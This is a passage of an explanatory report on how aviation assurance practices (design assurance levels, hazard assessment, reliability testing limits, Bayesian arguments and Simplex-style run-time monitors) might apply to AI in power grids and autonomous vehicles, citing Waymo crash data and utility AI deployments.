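# Aerospace Assurance Methods for AI in Power Grids and Autonomous Vehicles

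## What aerospace assurance requires, and where grids and vehicles use AI

Aerospace assurance is the set of engineering practices that aircraft and spacecraft builders use to show that a system is safe enough before people depend on it. These practices include hazard analysis, redundant hardware, strictly controlled development, mathematical proof and independent review. Civil aviation has an outstanding safety record under them. Engineers in other industries now look to them for help with artificial intelligence (AI) in systems such as power grids and autonomous vehicles, where a failure can black out a region or kill people.

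The fit is uncertain because these practices were developed for software that people write line by line against written requirements. Much commercial AI contains a learned component, meaning a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, together with the processing of its inputs and outputs. Aviation has little experience with such components in flight. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, reported that commercial aircraft carried no AI components, not even in the entertainment system. Airlines now use AI for many tasks on the ground, but Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* still describes safety-critical roles as a future goal. Grid operators and carmakers can therefore borrow a method with a long record on conventional systems, but aviation does not have a stock of certified AI for them to copy.

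### Assurance, faults and the V-shaped process

Assurance is the planned work that justifies confidence that a system meets its safety requirements. Much of it is verification and validation. Verification checks the product against its written requirements, while validation checks whether those requirements describe what people need. For example, a braking system can pass every verification test and still be dangerous on ice if its requirements don't cover icy roads.

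Engineers also distinguish random faults from design faults. A random fault is a physical failure, such as a broken chip, that affects one unit at a time. A design fault is an error in specification, code or training that is present in every copy of the product. Spare units protect well against random faults. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same given hour is about one in ten billion. This calculation does not hold when both computers run the same faulty program, because an input that makes one fail will also make the other fail. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A gap in a neural network's training is a design fault, so every car with the same network has the same blind spot.

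Aircraft development is usually drawn as a V. Engineers start at the top left with what the aircraft must do and work down through system requirements and architecture to individual pieces of software and hardware, which they code and build at the bottom. They then work up the right side, testing each piece, each subsystem and finally the whole aircraft against the requirements at the same level on the left. At every step they record which requirement each design element serves and which test covers it, a practice called traceability.

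All of this depends on having a precise requirement to test against. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe, a researcher at NASA's Langley centre, expresses such a requirement formally: if a condition ψ holds at the start and system S runs, S must finish in a state where φ is true. Goodloe calls a requirement that engineers can refine this far an "actionable specification". "Stay inside this boundary" qualifies because a computer can compare the aircraft's position with a map, but "Recognise a hummingbird" does not, because nobody knows how to write down what a hummingbird looks like in every photograph. Developers have a large set of labelled examples instead, so the lower left of the V lacks the precise specification that the tests on the right should check against. European regulators have proposed extending the V into a W, with extra steps for data and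 training.

### The aviation standards and the design assurance levels

Assurance in civil aviation relies mainly on four documents. SAE International, an engineering society, publishes those whose names begin with ARP, and RTCA, a standards body, publishes those whose names begin with DO.

| Standard | Subject | What engineers do under it |
|---|---|---|
| ARP4754B | Aircraft and systems | Set requirements, choose the architecture, assign assurance levels |
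| ARP4761A | Safety assessment | Identify failure conditions, rate their severity, analyse their causes |
| DO-178C | Software | Plan, write, trace and test code to the assigned level |
| DO-254 | Complex electronic hardware | Do the same for programmable and custom chips |

The safety assessment effectively comes first, because everything else uses its results. In the sequence Luettig and colleagues describe, safety engineers list the ways each function could fail, classify the consequences, and assign each failure condition a probability per flight hour that the design must meet. The classification also sets the design assurance level (DAL), a grade from A to E that determines how rigorous development must be. The table shows how these usually correspond for large aircraft, before any credit for architecture, and how many DO-178C objectives software developers must satisfy at each level.

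| DAL | Worst effect of failure | Usual limit per flight hour | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew near its limits | 10⁻⁷ | 69 |
| C | Major: significant extra workload, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 62 |
| D | Minor: slight extra workload or inconvenience | No numerical analysis required | 26 |
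| E | No safety effect | None | 0 |

A rate of 10⁻⁹ means one occurrence in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Analysts calculate such figures by combining the measured failure rates of hardware parts. They do not give software its own failure rate, because an error in a program appears every time the program receives the input that triggers it. The DAL instead sets how rigorously the software must be developed, so DAL A does not mean that software fails less than once in a billion hours. Large-aircraft rules also require that no single failure have a catastrophic effect, whatever its calculated probability.

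At level A, testers must show that each logical condition in every decision in the program can change that decision's outcome on its own, a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage. Goodloe notes that the usual coding guidelines forbid recursion and requests for more memory while the program runs, which limits designers' choices but keeps assurance manageable.

The assurance level depends on how a system is used, whatever its technology. Luettig and colleagues built ADIMA, a small neural-network system that identifies the lamp connected to an aircraft computer from its electrical behaviour. They considered it for cabin lighting at DAL D and for emergency lighting at DAL A. If ADIMA detects no lamps, the failure has no safety effect in cabin lighting, because the emergency lights still work, but it counts as hazardous in emergency lighting. Grid operators and carmakers face the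 same issue when they buy one model and put it to several uses.

NASA first classifies software by the kind of mission it serves. Class A covers systems for human spaceflight, and class B covers uncrewed spacecraft and large aeronautical vehicles. Class C covers mission support and major test facilities, and classes D to F range from research code down to office computing. Engineers then decide separately whether the software is safety-critical, meaning that it could cause a hazard or helps protect against one. Safety-critical software must meet extra requirements, including full modified condition/decision coverage of its safety-critical parts. A small program on a test stand can therefore have a low classification and still need strict treatment because it opens a fuel valve. Separate judgements would also suit a grid company, where a pricing tool may matter greatly to the business but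 play no part in any hazard.

### The AI in an autonomous vehicle

An autonomous vehicle repeats four tasks in sequence many times a second. Perception uses signals from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) to list nearby objects with their positions and speeds, and to locate the vehicle on a map. Prediction estimates where each moving object may go over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed. Control turns these into commands for the steering, brakes and motor.

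Learned components dominate perception, are common in prediction and increasingly appear in planning. Control usually remains conventional engineering, with equations that a specialist can analyse. Errors in one stage carry through to later stages. If perception misses a cyclist, prediction has no cyclist to extrapolate, so the planner can draw a path through the cyclist's position and the controller will follow it accurately. The vehicle can then hit the cyclist even though prediction, planning and control all met their own requirements.

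Some developers merge the stages into a single network that turns camera images into driving commands. Luettig and colleagues cite version 12 of Tesla's driving software as a significant step in this direction. A merged network may drive more smoothly, but it can remove the intermediate list of objects, one of the few places where an engineer could attach a requirement or a check.

Developers limit the problem by declaring an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the vehicle is designed to work, such as certain streets in dry weather below a certain speed. A driver-assistance system relies on an attentive driver to catch its mistakes, whereas in a driverless taxi the AI's output moves the vehicle with nobody at the wheel.

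### How people and machines control a grid

A power grid must match generation to consumption at every moment, and it uses several layers of control. Protective relays, the fastest layer, measure current and voltage on a piece of equipment, compare them with preset limits, and trip a circuit breaker when the readings indicate a fault such as a short circuit. This typically disconnects the faulty section in about a tenth of a second, too quickly for a person to intervene. Over the following seconds, governors at power stations adjust output as the grid's frequency drifts, and a central program sends correction signals to selected generators every few seconds.

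Above these layers, control-room staff monitor measurements from across the network, schedule generation, approve maintenance outages and order switching. Their main planning rule is the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to keep operating within limits after losing any single major element, such as a line, transformer or generator. Control-room software repeatedly simulates the loss of each element in turn, and if a loss would overload a neighbouring line, the operators rearrange the flows in advance.

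The N-1 criterion resembles aviation's ban on catastrophic single failures and has the same weakness, because it counts failures by piece of equipment. If thousands of batteries run the same trained controller, one bad response could remove many elements at once, and passing every N-1 study would not guarantee that the grid survives.

Simulation is also slow. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory argued, in a speech covered in POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, that uncertainty about demand, generation and weather creates billions of plausible scenarios, of which operators evaluate a handful. His teams train models on voltages, power and frequency to approximate the physics, which he claims makes studies of new data-centre connections up to a thousand times faster. The US Department of Energy included several grid projects among the 278 research awards it announced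 in July 2026. A fast approximation still needs checking against the slow calculation before anyone relies on it.

### AI that advises and AI that acts

For assurance, the most useful way to divide grid applications is to separate AI that gives a person information or a recommendation from AI that changes the physical system directly. In 2024, discussion was almost entirely about the first kind. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, published a white paper that year on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. ISON (2024), a network of system operators from several countries, described significant research exploring AI as decision support in operations and planning.

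By late 2026 grid operators were using AI tools, mostly for forecasting and paperwork. The clearest account is *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electric load. It describes two forecasting tools already in use, one for the charge left in grid batteries and one for large flexible loads. Both update hourly and forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. They average the results of several fairly simple models, and a neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather. Another tool, to find the bad input data behind odd market prices, was still in development. The existing rule-based checks had missed some of these errors for more than six months.

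PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, uses a Google-built tool called HyperQ to review applications to connect new power plants, including checking proof that a developer controls the site. Its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), ruled out anything more ambitious for the control room in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*: "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid". Duke Energy also uses AI in parts of its connection process, according to Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster*. ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for the same purpose, Walton (2026) reported in December in *Machine Learning Curves*. In New York, Con Edison uses AI to inspect equipment and the New York Power Authority uses it to analyze drone images of vegetation, according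 to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The state's regulators did not have a full picture of how utilities were using AI, and in September 2026 they gave the utilities 60 days to file an inventory of every use in their operations.

Control-room assistants come closer to live decisions. EPRI (2026), the electricity industry's research institute, offers one called aLLarMa for free testing. An operator types a question in plain English, and the application searches alarms and network data and returns a table, a diagram and an explanation written by a large language model. The 2026 version adds basic suggested actions. EPRI keeps the operational data separate from the language model and claims that this design eliminates invented answers. Each utility would want to test this strong claim on its own alarms. In an earlier-stage project, PNNL, a US national laboratory, is working with Amazon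 to try out AI tools for grid operators in a replica operations centre.

AI that acts has so far appeared mainly at the edges of the grid. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes systems that adjust heating and cooling in commercial buildings, shift consumption to cheaper hours, or control wind turbines. In a model of one very cold week in Europe, RAND found that the building controls more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%, while the turbine controls saved almost nothing. In separate simulations, overall performance began to slip as more grid operators gained AI, because those without it struggled to respond to unexpected moves by the others. This result comes from simulation, but an assessment of any single operator's tool would miss such a hazard.

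Advice can do harm too, so the division does not determine how much assurance a tool needs. In August 2003 the alarm software at an Ohio utility, which controlled no breakers, failed without warning. For more than an hour, operators did not know their alarms were dead while lines failed, and the blackout that followed cut power to some 50 million people. A language model that left a crucial alarm out of its summary could put operators in much the same position. Advice may also become a machine's settings. EPRI is experimenting with an AI assistant for engineering studies, and its protection agent is planned to update relay settings, among other duties. Once an engineer approves a wrong setting, the relay will apply it in a fraction of a second with no further review.

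*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reported that uneven or unauditable outputs were holding back wider use of AI at utilities. It quoted an expert who said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done. An EPRI initiative, SAFERai.power, whose members include NERC and PJM, may partly address this. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* describes plans for a shared framework with levels of autonomy and tiers of use, which would give the industry something closer to aviation's DALs.

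### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

Aviation's assurance methods assume a trained crew. Airline pilots hold licences, train for failures in simulators and fly in pairs. Grid operators have similar certification and simulator training, but ERCOT says few of its staff are prepared to develop or use machine-learning tools. Ordinary car drivers have passed one test, perhaps decades ago, and may be looking at their phones when a driver-assistance system requires them to intervene.

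Maintenance also differs. Airlines inspect and repair aircraft to an approved schedule and keep records of each part. The operator of a robotaxi fleet could do something similar, but a private owner may drive for months with a dirty camera or a badly aligned sensor. Much of the US grid dates from the 1960s and 1970s, and new software has to work with equipment from every decade since.

An airliner also spends most of its flight in controlled airspace, where controllers keep other traffic miles away. A car passes within a metre or two of pedestrians and cyclists whose routes are not known in advance and who sometimes break the rules, so there is no obvious limit to the situations it must handle.

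The last difference is how each system can respond to a failure. An aircraft crew can divert and land, and a car can often slow down and pull over, although stopping in a live lane is dangerous. A grid must keep running to be safe, because a total shutdown is the accident its operators are trying to prevent. Recovering from a shutdown is also slow, because most power stations need outside electricity to restart.

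## Classifying hazards and setting a failure target

Before engineers can assure a system, they have to decide which failures matter and how rare each one must be. In aviation they do this through a functional hazard assessment, the first step of the safety assessment.

Analysts list the functions and ask how each could fail. They treat every combination of function and failure as a separate failure condition, because the effects can differ widely. For example, an airliner's crew can divert to a longer runway if they know before landing that the wheel brakes have failed, but the aircraft may run off the end if they find out after touchdown. Analysts grade each condition, set its limit, and then divide that limit among the components that could cause the condition.

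Analysts work through guidewords such as "late", "wrong" and "absent" to avoid missing a failure condition. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) suggest in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that AI may need new guidewords, including "is a lie" and "is biased". These would suit a control-room assistant that summarises alarms.

All this depends on human judgement, which is where aircraft assurance has most often gone wrong. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) trace the failures to safety requirements that did not deal with every hazard, and attribute no modern aircraft accident to poor verification. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people. Its MCAS software could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had graded unintended MCAS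 activation as only "major" because it assumed pilots would quickly counter it.

### A vehicle that misses a pedestrian

One function of an autonomous vehicle is to report every person near its path in time for it to stop. Applying the guidewords to this function gives at least five failure conditions.

| Guideword | Failure condition | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Perception never reports the pedestrian | Collision at full speed |
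| Late | The report comes too late for the car to stop | Collision at reduced speed |
| Wrong | Perception reports a plastic bag instead of a person | The planner sees no reason to brake |
| Intermittent | The pedestrian drops in and out of the object list | Prediction cannot work out a path |
| Spurious | Perception reports a person who is not there | Hard braking, and a following car hits the vehicle |

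An Uber test vehicle that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a failure close to the "wrong" and "intermittent" conditions. The safety board found that its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept reclassifying her and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it could not predict her path.

Analysts also have to consider what happens after a first collision. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a San Francisco accident in which a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them under a driverless Cruise taxi, which then dragged the victim several yards. "Moves off with a person underneath" is a separate failure condition, which a list that ends at impact would omit.

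Aviation's grades fit these cases awkwardly. One pedestrian's death might count only as "hazardous", with a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Carmakers use ISO 26262, which grades hazards by the severity of injury, how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation, and whether anyone can still prevent the harm. A driverless taxi that misses a pedestrian on a city street would probably score worst on all three and receive the top grade, ASIL D. But ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and a neural network can miss a pedestrian while every part works as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers this problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

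Engineers usually start from human driving when they set the overall target. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts US deaths at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a target roughly ten times better, one death per billion miles. At 30 miles per hour this is 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which they round to 10⁻⁷. They doubt the public would accept this target, and cite Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen. Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year, and Diess thought even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. The target might therefore need to be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human driving.

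An invented example shows how engineers could allocate the more modest target:

- They give a tenth of it, 3 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, to missed pedestrians.
- They estimate that once every ten hours the car meets a pedestrian whom it will hit unless it reacts, and that one such collision in ten is fatal.
- The car may then miss 3 × 10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 3 × 10⁻⁷ of these encounters, or about one in 3.3 million.
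- If a separate emergency brake catches 99 of every 100 misses, the main perception system may miss one in 33,000.

The last step is valid only if the emergency brake still catches 99% of the cases that the main system misses. If both use a camera facing a low sun, they may well miss the same person. The limit also applies to encounters, not single images. If a detector misses 1% of images, its chance of missing ten in a row is higher than one in 10²⁰, because successive images show the same person in the same clothes against much the same background.

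### A grid controller that sends a wrong command

Suppose a learned controller keeps a grid's voltage within limits by adjusting transformers, capacitor banks and batteries. It also dispatches generators, telling them how much power to produce. A missing command is often the mildest failure, because equipment holds its last setting and operators may have time to notice. A late command can do more harm if somebody has switched a line in the meantime. A command in the wrong direction pushes the voltage further out of range, and commands that alternate too quickly can make it oscillate. The worst case is probably the same wrong command sent to many devices at once, which N-1 studies do not cover.

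The grade depends on the state of the network. A 200-megawatt dispatch error may have no effect on a mild night with ample reserves but overload a line on a hot afternoon. Analysts should therefore grade each condition for the worst network state in which the controller may operate, much as aircraft analysts consider each phase of flight.

Local errors can also spread. During the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, high voltage made generators disconnect, which raised the voltage further and made more generators disconnect. Nobody has blamed AI for the blackout, but a wrong voltage command from an AI system could start a similar sequence.

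Grid engineers measure harm mainly as lost load, the demand that the grid fails to supply. The best-known North American planning standard is "one day in ten years", which means having enough generation that planners expect a shortage on no more than one day per decade. It measures adequacy, or whether supply can cover demand, so it leaves out most control failures. It also does not account for how large or long a shortage is. A 100-megawatt shortage lasting one hour and a 5,000-megawatt shortage lasting twelve hours each count as one day, although the first leaves 100 megawatt-hours unserved and the second 60,000.

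Planners can use expected unserved energy to account for the size of outages, but because it is an average, it can hide rare disasters. In a 2004 analysis of 15 years of North American blackouts, Carreras and colleagues found that very large ones were much more common than a thin-tailed distribution would predict.

A useful target for a controller therefore specifies both the size of a loss and how often it may occur. A company might accept one uncontrolled loss of 300 megawatts per century, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Three hundred megawatts is a threshold at which US utilities must report such losses to the Department of Energy. If the controller sends a command every five minutes, and one wrong command in 100 arrives when the grid is too stressed to absorb it, the target allows about one wrong command in 100,000. The company would need a much stricter limit for a regional blackout.

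### Why aviation's number does not carry over

Aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ per hour applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately. Regulators derived the figure from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, roughly a tenth of them due to aircraft systems. This gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems combined. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each one 10⁻⁹.

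Bloomfield and Rushby reach the same figure from the rule that such a failure should not occur in the combined lifetime of all aircraft of one type. They put that lifetime at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each.

A robotaxi's overall fatal crash rate is therefore more comparable to the 10⁻⁷ for all systems than to the 10⁻⁹ for a single failure condition. If engineers divided a total of 3 × 10⁻⁸ equally among 100 fatal failure conditions, each would get 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is stricter than the aviation limit. Fleet size also matters. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, or about 107 billion hours at 30 miles per hour, so a failure condition with a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour in every car would occur about 100 times a year.

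### How long a test would take

If a system fails at a constant rate *p* per hour, the probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−*pt*). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than *p*, testers need a failure-free run so long that a system with rate *p* would have at most a 5% chance of completing it. Solving e^(−*pt*) = 0.05 gives *t* = ln 20 ÷ *p*, or about 3/*p*. For a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, that is about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years. Running 1,000 copies day and night would reduce this to 342 years. One failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7/*p*, and if engineers then change the software, the earlier hours were run on a different system from the one being assessed.

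NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also argued that running several versions of a program does not avoid the problem, because testers would have to show that the versions fail independently, which takes just as much testing.

Littlewood and Strigini similarly showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that after *t* hours without failure, and with no other evidence, the chance of another *t* hours without failure is only about 50%. If every failure rate seems equally plausible at the start, the chance of surviving a further *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*), which equals one half when *s* = *t*.

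Even modest targets are hard to confirm. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that testers must sample randomly from real operating conditions, reproduce the environment accurately, judge every result correctly and assume that the future will resemble the past.

Confirming a failure target is also harder for a grid company, which has only one grid, than for a taxi company that can add up miles from thousands of cars. To confirm a target of one large loss per century, the grid company would need 300 years without such a loss. It can simulate those years quickly, but the result depends on how accurately the simulator models rare, stressed conditions.

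### What robotaxi mileage can resolve

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND applied the 3/*p* rule to cars. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous vehicles cause no more than the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour.

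The industry has now reached this distance. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. At its pace of millions of miles a week, it must have passed 275 million soon afterwards.

Some crashes over those miles were fatal, however. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists a multi-vehicle collision in San Francisco, the death of a motorcyclist in Arizona, and a later crash in Dallas. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them, but Kalra and Paddock's calculation does not account for fault. At the national human rate, about three or four people would have died over the same distance. If only the San Francisco and Arizona crashes fall within Waymo's total, the 95% upper limit on its rate of fatal crashes is still about 2.3 per 100 million miles. That limit is too high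 to show an improvement on human drivers, even before adjusting for the difference between counting crashes and counting deaths.

Less severe outcomes happen often enough to compare. The table sets Waymo's counts of these outcomes on surface streets in five metropolitan areas beside the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance there. The approximate counts follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages.

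| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Can the data show a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | About 180 | About 1,020 | Yes, 82% fewer |
| Crash with any airbag deployed | About 80 | About 440 | Yes, 82% fewer |
| Crash with serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | Yes, 95% fewer |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 7 | 93 | Yes, 93% fewer |
| Rear-end crash with injury | 88 | 169 | Yes, 48% fewer |
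| Head-on crash with airbag deployed | 9 | 13 | No |
| Fatal crashes alone | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | No, too few miles |
| Freeway crashes | Excluded | Excluded | No, too few miles |

The reductions in injuries are probably real. Kusano and colleagues published peer-reviewed comparisons at 7.1 million miles in 2024 and 56.7 million in 2025, and Waymo applies the same methods to its newer data. An earlier Waymo summary gave a 92% reduction in pedestrian injury crashes at 56.7 million miles, almost the same as the latest figure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all companies that report to the federal regulator. It does not use mileage, so it cannot give crash rates, but its results are consistent with the reductions.

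Waymo staff wrote much of this research, so outside checks are valuable. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* examined all 45 crashes over six months that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and judged Waymo clearly not to blame for a large majority of them.

Careless comparisons can mislead in either direction. According to the Los Angeles Times, Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, but its fleet was growing, and the car was standing still in 82 of the 186 crashes reported so far in 2026. Comparing figures in different units can also mislead. Waymo notes that the US had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's crashed vehicles with the lower figure makes the fleet look about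 1.7 times worse than it is.

The human benchmark also needs corrections. Waymo adjusts it for the districts where its cars drive and assumes that 32% of injury crashes never reach police records. The 32% figure is a national estimate and may not suit each city. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a robotaxi outperforms a sober, attentive driver. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' concern that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. The total also combines many software releases, whereas the 3/*p* calculation assumes one unchanged system.

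A good average can hide a specific condition in which a system fails. In November 2026 California ordered Waymo off its freeways as an "imminent hazard", and the company linked the order to construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The Bulgarian newspaper Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) quoted a state spokesman as saying that three driverless cars entered a construction zone on 5 November. A day later, another car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The state said similar incidents occurred in May.

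None of this would appear in a table of injury crashes on surface streets. A hazard assessment would list "enters an active work zone" as a separate failure condition with its own limit, and engineers could look for it before anyone was hurt.

### Shortening the test with prior evidence

Airliners win approval without 3 billion hours of testing because engineers also examine how they designed and built each system. Bloomfield and Rushby explain how conservative Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with tests. Reviewers first state their confidence *c* that the system has no relevant fault. If it does have one, they assume the least favourable failure rate. After *t* hours without failure, the probability of another 10*t* hours without failure is at least the smallest value of

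[*c* + (1 − *c*)*x*¹¹] ÷ [*c* + (1 − *c*)*x*],

where *x* is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the test, anywhere from 0 to 1. With *c* at 95%, the result is about 96%. The gain over testing alone is large, because the Littlewood and Strigini formula gives only a 9% chance of surviving ten times as long as the test. But nearly all of the confidence comes from the reviewers' starting point. If they begin at 50%, they end at about 60%.

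Engineers can shorten the initial test further by seeking confidence for one year at a time, an approach known as bootstrapping. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a new system with few copies in service might need confidence for only 100,000 hours in its first year, which takes 10,000 hours of testing. Experience from that year then supports confidence for the next, when more copies are running. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, objects to bootstrapping when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that early users bear more risk, but consider this acceptable if strong prior evidence keeps the initial risk tolerable.

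Such a prior is hard to justify for a learned component. Nobody can reasonably be 95% confident that a pedestrian detector has no faults, since developers usually know of images it gets wrong. Reviewers could start from a weaker claim, such as a high probability that its miss rate is below some limit, but they would still need evidence for that limit. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore prefer to base the argument on simpler parts that check the learned component.

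This should be easier for some grid controllers than for cars. Engineers can inspect every line of a program that rejects voltage commands outside a fixed range, but a device that checks for missed pedestrians has to detect pedestrians itself.

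## Limiting the AI with a run-time monitor and a fallback

Engineers who cannot show that a learned component is safe enough by itself can surround it with simpler parts that limit what it may do. A run-time monitor checks the component while the system operates, and a fallback takes control if the monitor detects a dangerous command. Aviation engineers call this run-time assurance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that systems need it even after long testing, because changing conditions, uncertain sensors and incomplete models always leave a gap in the evidence developers can gather beforehand.

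### How the Simplex architecture divides the work

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It pairs a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can analyse fully. One of Sha's examples was the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller has a backup that uses the 747's older control laws. The standards body ASTM International turned the idea into a standard practice, F3269, in 2017. The first edition covered drones, and a 2021 revision extended it to other aircraft.

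A system that follows F3269 repeats roughly these steps many times a second:

1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command.
2. A separately assured input stage checks the sensor data and passes them to the monitor.
3. The monitor works out whether the fallback could still recover the aircraft if the command went ahead.
4. If recovery would still be possible, a switch passes the command on unchanged.
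5. If not, the switch gives control to the fallback, which might level the wings, climb or hold position.
6. The complex controller regains control once the aircraft is well clear of danger, with enough margin to stop the switch flicking back and forth.

With this design, engineers have to show that the monitor catches every dangerous command and that the fallback can recover from any state in which it may receive control, but they don't have to prove that the network always flies well. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that verifying the monitor and fallback does not become harder as the network grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat this work when they change the network.

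But developers must still assure the AI function to at least DAL C when the monitor, switch and fallback must meet DAL A, according to the account of current practice in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023). The monitor must also detect every failure of the AI function under all operating conditions, and no such failure may disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues think engineers could meet the last requirement by isolating the monitor from the AI, but they doubt that a learned function can reach DAL C or that a monitor can catch all its failures. Developers can also claim the reduction from DAL A to DAL C only once, so they can't use it if the wider system's designers already have.

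The network's quality still matters because the monitor can miss dangerous commands. Suppose the network outputs a dangerous command once every 100 hours and the monitor misses one in 100,000 of them. Dangerous commands then get through at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a retrained network outputs one every hour, the rate rises to 10⁻⁵ per hour with the same monitor.

### The last moment at which the fallback can take over

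Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that satisfy a safety rule now from states in which the system can keep satisfying it. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but it would need about 125 metres to stop, even braking at 8 m/s². The monitor therefore has to intervene while the fallback can still prevent a violation.

For a car approaching a wall, the smallest safe distance is

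*d* = *vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)² ÷ 2*b*,

where *v* is the car's speed, *T* is the delay before the brakes act, *a* is the hardest the network could accelerate during that delay, and *b* is the weakest braking the engineers are prepared to count on. At 20 m/s, or about 45 miles per hour, with a delay of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 4 m/s², the car needs about 65 metres.

Aircraft boundaries are harder to compute. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that fly in formation at the same altitude and must stay at least 30 metres apart. Describing their positions and velocities takes eight numbers. If engineers divided the range of each number into 100 steps, they would have 10¹⁶ combinations to check in advance. A monitor can avoid this by simulating the fallback manoeuvre in every cycle, starting from the state that the proposed command would produce.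 If the simulated aircraft stay far enough apart, the monitor allows the command.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) extends this design so that engineers do not have to prove the fallback controller safe in advance. In each cycle, the fallback controller supplies a complete recovery plan. If the plan passes the monitor's check, the system stores it and accepts the AI's new command. Otherwise, the system carries out the last plan that passed. In a case study with groups of F-16s, this prevented collisions even though the neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

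Some monitors adjust the AI's command instead of replacing it. Engineers define a margin *h*, such as how far the distance between two aircraft exceeds the required minimum, and the monitor keeps *h* from shrinking faster than *αh* per second. With *α* at 0.5, aircraft with a margin of 40 metres may approach each other at up to 20 m/s, but at a margin of 4 metres the limit is 2 m/s. The corrections start earlier and are gentler than a sudden switch to a fallback.

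### Evidence from flight

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has used on F-16 fighters since 2014, has the best flight record. It is designed to prevent accidents in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), these accidents account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

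Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It waits until the last instant so that it does not interfere with low flying, and the pilot can override it. Swihart and colleagues (2011), who helped develop the system, ranked its requirements in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions.

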